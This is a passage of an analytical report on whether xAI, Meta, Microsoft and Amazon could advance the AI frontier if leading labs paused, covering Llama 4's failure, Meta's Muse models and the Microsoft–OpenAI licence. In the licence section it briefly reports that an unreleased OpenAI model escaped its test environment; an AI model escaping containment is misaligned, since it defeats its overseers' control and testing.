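On the more favourable reading, Colossus kept xAI competitive. Having its own chips let the company train a much larger base model soon after losing its founders, and then an even larger one. Alderson also argues that SpaceX has a real advantage in construction, because established cloud companies are used to projects that take years. SpaceX can make money from that advantage by renting out capacity. At $2.17 billion a month, the original contracts with Anthropic and Google would take about 18 months to repay the roughly $40 billion that Alderson estimates xAI spent building the capacity, before running costs. SpaceX could put that money into the next cluster, or into the people and data that xAI lacks.

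Alderson nonetheless concludes that xAI increasingly resembles a property company "with a frontier lab attached". On this reading, SpaceX began leasing out the chips because Grok couldn't earn enough from them. The order of events supports this explanation, since xAI's lag grew, its founders left and downloads fell before SpaceX signed the first lease. Each lease then helped a competitor serve more customers.

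The evidence better supports the second reading of why SpaceX started renting out chips, but it doesn't show that xAI's research has failed for good. Chips made the summer's recovery possible, though they hadn't been enough to prevent the decline before it. The recovery came after SpaceX started working with Cursor, which it has since bought. Cursor had the data and coding expertise that xAI hadn't developed itself.

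xAI's delays would matter less if the leading labs stopped. If Grok 5 comes out in February 2027 and beats Claude Opus 5.5, it will have beaten a model that Anthropic released the previous September and has already surpassed. Had the leading labs stopped releasing and training models in September, the same Grok 5 could have put xAI in first place, however late it was. Advancing the frontier after that would be harder. xAI improved Grok mainly with larger base models, longer reinforcement learning and data from Cursor, all of which follow methods that the leading labs had already shown to work.

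## Meta's path from FAIR to Muse and whether research strength can be rebuilt

Unlike xAI, Meta had a world-class AI research laboratory for years before it tried to build frontier language models. It also had plenty of chips and money. Yet the model it released in April 2025 was disappointing. Meta then rebuilt its AI effort around new people, and 18 months later it was selling a model close to the best. Its record is a good test of the third premise, that a second-tier developer has the research depth to advance the frontier.

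To find new training methods and make them work at scale, a developer needs research good enough for other researchers to build on. It also needs skill at large training runs, where chips fail often and a bad decision can waste months. Finally, it needs an organisation that connects the two by testing new ideas on larger and larger models and deciding which ones go into the next release. By 2024 Meta was good at research and at large runs but bad at connecting them.

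### What FAIR gave the field

Facebook, now Meta, founded its research lab FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. FAIR's researchers largely chose their own subjects and published most of their results and code.

FAIR's most widely used work is PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks. A researcher describes a model in the programming language Python, and PyTorch calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's errors. FAIR released it in 2017, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard tool in 2020.

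FAIR also did a lot to develop self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it. Pretraining a language model is one example. In 2019 FAIR researchers and colleagues trained Google's BERT language model for longer on more text and got much better results from nearly the same design. A year later, FAIR's wav2vec 2.0 learned from 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech and then became a usable speech recogniser with only ten minutes of transcribed recordings.

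FAIR released the first Llama models in February 2023. The version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests. GPT-3 was almost three years old by then, but the result showed how much a small model could gain from more training text.

None of this guaranteed Meta a frontier language model, partly because anyone could use what FAIR published. In April 2024, for example, its researchers showed that a model can learn better by predicting several future tokens at once. That December, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a version of the method in its V3 model.

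FAIR also worked at a distance from Meta's products. TBPN Digest's *Will Brown breaks down Meta's AI talent raid* (2025) contrasts its research, which was free of product deadlines, with the experience of the roughly 20 senior researchers Meta was recruiting in June 2025, who had taken models from research to release. Many of Meta's own people with that experience had left. Much of the team behind the early Llama models had gone to the French company Mistral, according to Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. Meta gave the later Llama models to a product group outside FAIR, and LeCun argued publicly that language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence.

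The product group showed it could run a very large training job in 2024, when it trained the biggest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 H100 chips. Meta reported 466 interruptions over 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, but the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The result was the best open-weight model at the time.

Llama 3's success hid Meta's failure to prepare for later models, as Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, described in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. A lab normally has some people building the current base model, others improving it for the next release and others looking for entirely new approaches. Bosworth said Meta had moved everyone's best ideas into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When it started on Llama 4,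 it was behind on reasoning and mixture-of-experts designs because nobody had been preparing them.

### The failure of Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Scout had 109 billion parameters and Maverick had 400 billion, with 17 billion active in each. Meta also announced Behemoth, which was still in training and had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta used Behemoth's outputs to train the two smaller models, a technique called *distillation*.

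An experimental version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, came second on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Meta released a different version, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which would be more serious than tuning it to please voters. A Meta AI executive called the accusation "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026 LeCun, who had left Meta by then, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. That would explain the inflated scores even if Meta had not trained on the test questions. The released version of Maverick was about ten months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

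Meta delayed Behemoth and never released it. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the model's failure to poor data, weak leadership and two design choices. The report is a reconstruction from outside Meta, but it fits Bosworth's account of a team without tested ideas.

One of the design choices was Behemoth's use of "chunked" attention. *Attention* is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. It takes about *n*²/2 comparisons for a text of *n* tokens, so long texts require a lot of computation. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks of *c* tokens and compares tokens only within each block, which takes about *nc*/2 comparisons. For a text of 64,000 tokens in blocks of 8,000, this reduces the total from about two billion to 256 million.

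But the first token in each block can't access anything before it, so the model can lose track of an argument that crosses from one block to the next. Some of Behemoth's layers covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think there were too few of them. The flaw is especially bad for a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps. Meta apparently didn't have the tests that would have revealed the flaw early.

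The other choice concerned how the model divides work among its "experts", the parts of a mixture-of-experts network. For each token, a small component called a router scores every expert. Most developers send each token to the *k* experts with the highest scores. Some experts then get far more tokens than others, which slows training and leaves the rest undertrained. Meta started with a method called expert choice, which gives every expert the same number of tokens:

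tokens per expert = *k* × tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts

With 128,000 tokens in a batch, 16 experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert gets the 8,000 tokens that score highest for it. This keeps the chips evenly busy. But when the model answers a user, it produces one token at a time, so the router has only a few tokens to rank instead of the 128,000 it had in training. Meta changed to the usual method partway through the training run, and the model was clearly worse than one trained that way from the start.

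During the run, Meta also replaced public collections of web pages with pages from its own crawler, then struggled to clean and deduplicate them at that scale.

Better management might have caught these problems. According to Patel and colleagues, different groups favoured different research directions and no leader chose between them. Meta added some design changes to the model without running an *ablation*, an experiment that compares a model with and without the change. It had the chips and the people to run such experiments, so the failure lay mainly in how it organised them.

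### Buying a new laboratory

Zuckerberg decided to start again. In September 2025 he said he hadn't felt that Meta was "on the trajectory that we needed to be at the frontier", according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. Earlier, when The Information asked why he was hiring so fast, he said he saw early signs of models improving themselves.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Alexandr Wang, then 28, who had run it. Scale had worked with most of the leading developers, but Wang hadn't built a frontier model himself. Meta also gained Scale staff who specialised in testing models, which the Llama team had done badly. On 30 June Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI groups into Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025).

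Zuckerberg recruited researchers personally. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, about 100 times what comparable researchers earned. Some leaders at OpenAI turned down offers of around a billion dollars. Meta also tried to buy the startups Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, but both refused. Stratechery quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some candidates hesitated because Meta had reorganised its AI teams so often and they found Zuckerberg's plan for "superintelligence" vague.

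Even at these prices, people cost Meta much less than computing power. If all of the roughly 50 members of the planned team had received $200 million over four years, Meta would have paid $2.5 billion a year. Meta said in July 2026 that its AI-related investments could reach $145 billion that year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Other large companies could also afford such a team, but they can hire only as many experienced researchers as are willing to move.

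*The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a later SemiAnalysis report (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), says that Meta had hired at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, mostly from OpenAI. They included Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT and became the new lab's chief scientist, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on reinforcement learning for OpenAI's reasoning models. Jack Rae came from Google DeepMind and Joel Pobar from Anthropic. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung followed from OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines, which he had co-founded. Many of these people had experience building the reasoning models that Meta lacked.

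At least two of the new researchers went back to OpenAI within weeks. In April 2026 Meta hired three people from OpenAI's computing team, and by July one of them had quit over the culture of Meta's infrastructure group.

The older research organisation suffered more. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and its AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, the small group of new recruits building the next models. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make a decision. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company to build AI that better understands the physical world. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, also left that month.

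Meta had hired people who knew how to build frontier models while losing some of its best-known scientists. This made sense for catching up, but it is less clear that it was good for finding methods nobody had tried, which was more FAIR's kind of work.

The new structure didn't end internal rivalry. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta set up a separate applied AI unit alongside Wang's lab, which many people saw as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. In May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write tasks for reinforcement learning. Kan and colleagues consider this a major advantage, since good tasks are hard to write and leading labs will pay $5,000 or more for one.

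### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, changing the model's design, the training procedure and the choice of data.

To measure the improvement, Meta trained a series of small models and fitted a *scaling law*, a curve that relates training compute to performance. It found that the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, that is about two years of progress, and Meta made it in the year between the two models. That is impressive, but Maverick was already well behind when it came out, so much of the gain probably came from adopting what other labs already knew.

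Meta also wrote that Muse Spark was much more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". This claim would be better evidence of original research if the comparison included the best closed models. But outsiders generally don't know how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic spent on a base model, so Meta was probably comparing its methods with those used for open-weight models.

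The team had also learned to do reinforcement learning at scale, which is often unstable. Meta tracked how often the model solved a problem in a single attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 16 tries about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶), but a model that always repeats the same approach gains nothing from the extra attempts. Both measures rose steadily during training, so Muse Spark became more reliable without losing its variety of approaches. It also improved on problems it hadn't seen in training.

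Meta kept Muse Spark's size and design secret at launch, according to *Life After Llama*. It revealed more in October, when it released Muse Spark 1.2 as an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open. NVIDIA's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta’s Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and sends each token to eight of its 256 experts. Behemoth had adopted this usual kind of routing too late.

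Pretraining such a model on 40 trillion tokens would take roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. The token count is a guess, but the total is less than a third of what the largest Llama 3 model took in 2024. Meta's recovery therefore began with better methods rather than more compute.

Meta then scaled up with Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called a "much larger and more advanced class of models". Meta trained it at Prometheus, its data-centre complex in Ohio. Zuckerberg recalled in an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), *Muse Wonder*, that by the end of 2025 he had been preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion to computing without having seen the models.

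Prometheus has a problem similar to the one xAI had in Memphis, because Meta has spread it over 27 data centres on six campuses, one of them at least 75 kilometres from the rest. Meta built a network for it with a planned total capacity of about 22 petabits a second. Meta's engineers describe Prometheus as working like a single machine, but Kan and colleagues say that signals still take too long to travel for all the sites to train in step, so pretraining can run within one region while reinforcement learning spreads across many.

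*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chips used to train Muse Wonder spent more than 85% of their time on useful work in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Interruptions came once every 47,000 chip-hours on average, which would mean one about every 28 minutes on 100,000 chips.

The Llama 3 run had one interruption per 46,000 chip-hours, almost the same rate as in 2026. Meta was therefore about as good at keeping a large run going in 2024 as in 2026, though the 2026 result was harder to achieve because the hardware was newer and more complicated. This also supports the view that Llama 4 failed because of bad decisions about what to train.

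Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) argues that the larger base model made the new models more versatile. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks like those it had emphasised after pretraining, and on others that it hadn't. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Meta would have predicted from Muse Spark's results and the new model's score on the familiar ones. If this is right, Muse Wonder's improvement didn't come only from practising for tests, though Meta chose both sets of tasks.

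Meta's launch results should also be read with some caution. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a Korean analysis, notes that the Wonder models led on seven of the 14 tests in Meta's table, while Claude Opus 5.5 led on six. Muse Wonder Full accounted for most of the seven. Meta reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5% on a test of long software projects, but it scored 53.1% on the test's official leaderboard, only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

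| Date | Release | Months after the new lab began | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 3 months before | Meta's first mixture-of-experts Llama models |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | 9 | New pretraining and reinforcement learning methods |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 12 | Better work as an agent at low cost |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 13 | The version that Meta later released with open weights |
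| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 14 | Better coding and work as an agent |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 15 | Larger base model, trained at Prometheus |

Meta took about nine months from the reorganisation to produce a model six months behind the frontier, and about 15 months to produce Muse Wonder, which could compete with the best models on sale. Meta counts 14 months because it dates the overhaul from August 2025. A company without Meta's chips, data and engineers would probably need longer.

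### Inventing methods and repeating them

Meta has clearly rebuilt its ability to train large models. It is much less certain whether Meta can also find the methods it would need to overtake OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind if they stopped advancing.

Most of what Meta has disclosed follows other labs. Muse Spark Open's design is very close to the one DeepSeek published for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. That model had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and also sent each token to eight of 256 experts. In September 2024, well before Meta had a strong reasoning model, OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could produce them. Meta introduced Muse Spark's "Contemplating" mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel, to compete with similar modes from Google and OpenAI.

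Meta's speed also suggests that it was catching up on known methods. A company with a backlog of known methods to adopt will move quickly at first, and more slowly once it has used them up. Between Maverick and Muse Spark, Meta's best model advanced by about 16 months of frontier progress in 12 months, or 1.3 times the frontier's pace. Over the next four months, up to Muse Spark 1.2, it advanced by only about two months of frontier progress. These figures are rough because Maverick's score comes from an earlier version of the Epoch index.

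Meta's progress may also have been slower over the summer because it was making small updates to Muse Spark while it prepared a larger model. Such updates usually bring less improvement than a new base model. Muse Wonder was a much bigger advance than those updates.

People at Meta have doubted its progress too. In June 2026, a former employee quoted in *Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* said that Wang and Zuckerberg had set "a pretty low bar for Muse Spark". Meta replied that Wang had built one of the strongest research teams in the industry and laid the foundations for more advanced models. The employee who told Axios in August that Meta still felt behind was referring to both the performance and the development of its models. The remark about development matters more here, because a lab can release a good model while its next one is still far behind its rivals' unreleased work.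 Both employees spoke before Muse Wonder came out.

Kan and colleagues were more optimistic in July. They thought Meta had the best chance of catching up of any large technology company outside the leading labs, because it was on course to have excellent data, researchers and computing power, but they didn't expect it to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's large lead over the standard Muse Wonder in November suggests that Meta hadn't caught up by then.

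There are still good reasons to think Meta could invent new methods. Some of the people it hired had done so before. Jason Wei, for example, was the lead author of the 2022 Google paper that showed how much better language models solve problems when they write out their reasoning. Developers also keep their best methods secret, so Meta's public posts may leave out its most original work. And a lab that is behind has little reason to try risky ideas while proven ones bring quicker gains, so Meta might do more exploratory research if it had no other lab's methods left to copy.

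But researchers who succeeded at OpenAI or Google won't necessarily succeed at Meta. Wei and the others made their discoveries with particular colleagues, in organisations that gave them the time and chips to try things that might fail. Meta spent heavily on a small group with an urgent product to deliver, and cut jobs at the laboratory where it had done most of its open-ended research. Better evidence of strong research would be a method that Meta developed first and the leading labs then adopted, as OpenAI once adopted PyTorch.

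A slowdown could make it easier for Meta to hire. Researchers who disagreed with a pause, or just wanted to keep training larger models, might leave the leading labs for a company that was still doing so. Those who supported the pause would be harder to recruit, however much Meta offered. Each recruit would bring knowledge of what had worked at a leading lab before they left. This makes hiring another way to follow the leaders, and once they had stopped making new discoveries, it would bring Meta experienced people but few new methods.

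## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and its own research

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, so it can learn under contract some of what Meta had to hire people from the leading labs to learn. If OpenAI stopped training, Microsoft might be able to start from OpenAI's latest model without having to catch up first. How far it could get from there depends on what the licence covers and how good Microsoft's own researchers are.

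### The agreements in order

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in $13 billion by April 2026, according to Foley. In return it got exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, which OpenAI had defined as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a person. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this early to change the deal.

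Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that the contract with OpenAI also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train. He called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Microsoft's weak models from before late 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what its researchers could have done without these limits.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's summary (2025), Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models OpenAI builds after reaching AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, end in 2030, or sooner if an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI.

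The summary excludes a model's design, its weights (the trained parameters) and the code for running and fine-tuning it from "research", so Microsoft keeps its rights to these for longer. Models meant only for internal use count as research. The summary doesn't mention the code and data for pretraining, but they are probably among the confidential methods. Lockwood, in online notes on the deal, found the wording unclear and asked whether Microsoft had rights to both the research and the excluded items. The most natural reading is that it did, on different terms.

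The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI, alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay within compute limits. The companies didn't publish the limits, but said they were much larger than the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

Such a limit could matter soon. If it were ten times the compute of the largest training run in October 2025, and training compute tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example, the largest runs would reach it after about 25 months, in late 2027. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, predicted a thousandfold increase over three years, or tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached the limit in October 2026.

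In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, so OpenAI can license them to other companies.

| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive rights until AGI | Rights until 2032 | Rights until 2032, no longer exclusive |
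| OpenAI's research methods | Microsoft had rights to them | Rights until 2030 or confirmed AGI | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own AGI research | Forbidden | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Limits on training compute | Applied to Microsoft's own models | Apply to AGI work that uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |
| Deciding that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI declares it and a panel checks | Not mentioned |
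| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Until confirmed AGI | Until 2030, with a cap |

### Which terms still apply

The licence to models and products still applies. Microsoft told investors in its July 2026 *Form 10-K* that it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". Microsoft is probably still free to pursue AGI too. The companies described the April deal as an amendment, which normally leaves other terms in place, and Microsoft has openly continued its research since then.

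It is less clear whether Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's research methods. Those rights should last until 2030 if the amendment did not change them, but neither the April announcement nor the passage about OpenAI in Microsoft's annual report mentions them. Earlier, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies said jointly that the October terms had not changed. In April they gave no such assurance about the terms missing from the announcement.

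Some evidence suggests that Microsoft still had inside information about OpenAI's models in October 2026. According to 凤凰网, Suleyman told staff that month that Microsoft had privately tested its new base model, MAI-Base-2, against OpenAI's models, including "Spud", the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. He claimed that MAI-Base-2 was better and had needed only a quarter of the compute. He could make that comparison only if he knew roughly how much compute OpenAI had used, which OpenAI hasn't made public. But Microsoft could know this about a finished model without knowing how OpenAI planned to build the next one.

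### If OpenAI stopped and Microsoft carried on

Suppose that OpenAI stopped training in January 2027 and Microsoft had a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, including its weights. Microsoft's simplest option would be to keep running the model, which the licence clearly allows. It knows how to do this because it already sells OpenAI's models through Azure. In July Microsoft told investors that its Maia 200 chip was running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. Continuing to run GPT-6.2 Astra would keep Microsoft's products competitive but wouldn't advance the frontier.

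Microsoft could also fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples or tasks. Under the October agreement, Microsoft kept the rights to OpenAI's code for this. With enough reinforcement learning on, say, chip design, Microsoft might well make the model better at it than anything OpenAI had sold. This is probably the quickest way for Microsoft to advance the frontier, at least in some subjects.

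But reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing a success to reward. Microsoft could start with easier problems and work up, but it would probably need a better base model for the hardest ones.

Microsoft could resume pretraining on new text to improve the base model. Developers usually make the adjustments to the parameters smaller towards the end of a training run, so Microsoft would have to make them larger again for the model to learn much. The model could then forget some of what it knew unless the new text included enough material similar to the original data. Having that data and the running averages that the training program keeps for each parameter would help, but OpenAI and Microsoft's published terms don't mention either, and a finished model doesn't include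 them. A much larger base model would usually have to start from random parameters anyway.

Distillation would let Microsoft use OpenAI's model to train a new one. A company that buys access to a model usually sees only the tokens it produces. With the weights, Microsoft could also record the probability *q* that OpenAI's model gives to every possible next token. It could then train its own model, which gives probabilities *p*, to minimise:

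−Σ *q* log *p*

If OpenAI's model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 30%, the new model learns that both words fit, so it learns more per token than it would from seeing only "big". Generating the training data also takes relatively little compute. If OpenAI's model had 100 billion active parameters, producing 10 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

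Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions, so a perfect student would make exactly the same predictions as its teacher. Distillation could give Microsoft a cheaper model or one with a different design. To surpass the teacher, Microsoft would still need new data, more reinforcement learning or better methods.

Whether Microsoft may build a rival to OpenAI in these ways depends on unpublished terms. The companies evidently foresaw this in the October agreement, which set compute limits for AGI systems that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology. If that clause still applies, Microsoft can go ahead within the limits. But the words "for integration into our products" in Microsoft's annual report could describe a narrower licence. The public texts also don't specify who decides whether a project is aimed at AGI, whether a distilled model counts as using OpenAI's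 technology, or whether the limits include the compute that OpenAI used for the original model.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much the licence might help. In that example, a follower that slowed to half pace after passing the leaders' public models advanced the frontier by only half a month's progress in the first year. If it had started with the best public model, it would have spent six months making up the leaders' three months of unreleased progress, then advanced the frontier by three months' progress in the remaining six months. If it had also had the leaders' unreleased models, it would have advanced the frontier by six months' progress over the year.

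Microsoft's position is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so Microsoft would still be behind the frontier with OpenAI's model. It would also need good researchers to keep up even half the old pace.

### What the licence leaves out

The most important gap in Microsoft's licence may be OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI had at least one in August, when a model escaped its test environment. The October agreement counted models meant only for internal use as research, so Microsoft had rights to them. If those research rights have since lapsed, the licence probably does not cover such models.

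A lab that had stopped because a model was dangerous would also be reluctant to hand it over. The October agreement made Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies didn't explain what these were or who would judge them. Microsoft warned investors in its annual report that its access to partners' technology could change.

A finished model also contains little information about the experiments behind it, since it reflects only the ideas that the lab adopted. Without records of those experiments, Microsoft might spend months testing ideas that OpenAI had already rejected. Even good records wouldn't include everything OpenAI's engineers know, such as which warning signs in a large training run they can safely ignore.

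Microsoft could get some of this knowledge by hiring people. In March 2024, it hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI, including Suleyman, and paid the company a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. But they were protesting against their board, and fewer might leave over a pause they had helped choose.

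### The superintelligence team

On 6 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI announced the new agreement, Microsoft set up the MAI Superintelligence Team. Suleyman (2025) described the team's aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people.

In 2026 Suleyman began working full-time on superintelligence. He said he had planned the move for nine months and that the new contract with OpenAI had made it possible, according to a news summary by dearhueman.pages.dev. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that by August Ali Farhadi was leading the team within Suleyman's division. Farhadi had run the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, and Microsoft hired other researchers from there. The institute had trained language models from scratch and published the data and code, so these recruits brought experience of pretraining, though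 on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's.

Microsoft's stated purpose has been largely commercial. Farhadi described "self-sufficiency" in AI as a long-term mission and talked about adapting models to particular industries. The team's first models, in April 2026, were for transcription, speech and images, which VentureBeat called three of the most commercially valuable uses of AI.

| Date | Models | Size or training scale |
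|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | MAI-1 | About 15,000 H100s |
| April 2026 | MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, MAI-Image-2 | Specialised models for speech and images |
| 2 June 2026 | Seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI-Thinking-1 has 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active; MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion, 5 billion of them active |
| 15 October 2026 | MAI-Base-2 | 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active |
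| 17 November 2026 | Seven models, including MAI Code 2 and MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Microsoft emphasised their low prices |

Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1, its first large reasoning model, on a base model called MAI-Base-1. According to Lockwood, Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Nvidia Blackwell chips on a single fast network. Willison (2026) notes that most of the web text came from Microsoft's own crawler, which collected about 1.2 trillion pages.

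Pretraining MAI-Base-1 took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. If each chip was 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, the run took about nine days. It used only about a sixteenth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so Microsoft hadn't yet shown that it could manage a training run on the largest scale.

MAI-Base-2 has more than twice as many active parameters. If Microsoft trained it on the same number of tokens, it needed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suleyman's comparison implies that OpenAI's model needed four times as much, or about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is believable for a leading lab, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fourfold saving is equivalent to about 15 months of progress. Some of that saving probably arose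 because MAI-Base-2 was trained later than Spud, when everyone's methods had improved.

Suleyman was more cautious in public. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November he put the model's log-perplexity on OpenAI's own test at 0.819, "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Log-perplexity is the loss that pretraining minimises, so lower is better. OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8, so Microsoft's model was behind by at least 0.019, about a quarter of the improvement from GPT-3.5 (0.99) to GPT-4 (0.91).

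A frontier product also needs more than a good base model. After the November launch, Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its model for complex reasoning, so Microsoft apparently hadn't yet released a general reasoning model built on MAI-Base-2. Microsoft promoted the new models mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts MAI Code 2 at 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price.

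Microsoft also seems to spend much less on research than OpenAI. Microsoft's operating expenses rose by $4.9 billion in the year to June 2026, partly because of research compute, AI staff and data, while OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's is an increase rather than a total. Microsoft could clearly afford to spend more, since its operating income in the same financial year was $155 billion.

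Microsoft went from a ban on AGI research to a base model close to one of OpenAI's in about a year. That is good evidence that it can pretrain strong models, but it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's technology helped. If Microsoft used OpenAI's confidential methods, its own research ability is weaker than it appears, and OpenAI would have fewer new methods to share once it stopped training. Even if Microsoft developed every method itself, it could still check its progress against OpenAI's results and compute. Microsoft's researchers would have no such results to guide them once they moved past OpenAI's last model.

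## Amazon as investor, supplier and model developer

Like Microsoft, Amazon makes money from the leading labs while training its own models. It owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, rents computing power to them and sells their models to its cloud customers. But no known contract lets Amazon build on those models. If the labs slowed down, Amazon would have to rely on its own researchers, whom it has spent the past year reorganising.

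### The retreat from Nova

Amazon's first Nova models, released in December 2024, were about 19 months behind the frontier. A year later Amazon (2025) announced four Nova 2 models and Nova Forge, a service that lets customers add their own data early in a model's training. The Decoder found that Nova 2 undercut OpenAI and Google but still trailed the best models.

Amazon's AGI group, under Rohit Prasad, built text, image and video models. A separate AGI Lab in San Francisco, led by David Luan, worked on agents. Amazon founded the lab after acquiring the startup Adept in 2024.

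In December 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy put AI models, chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, who had overseen the design of Amazon's cloud infrastructure, according to Fortune (2025). Pieter Abbeel, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, took over frontier model research. He had joined Amazon from the robotics startup Covariant in 2024. Prasad left at the end of 2025 and Luan in February 2026. Amazon also closed the San Francisco site, where 80 people had worked.

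In June, DeSantis admitted that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, and said he hoped they would be among the leading models within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). By the end of July, Amazon had stopped developing most of the Nova line, including its most capable models. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon moved the resources to Abbeel's group, which was building a single new flagship model. An Amazon spokesperson denied that this was a retreat.

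Meta had also concentrated its efforts after Llama 4 failed, but it hired researchers who had built frontier models elsewhere. The best-known changes at Amazon were departures and closures. Abbeel's group had less new talent than Meta, as far as outsiders can tell, though it shared chips with fewer projects than before.

### What Ergo can do

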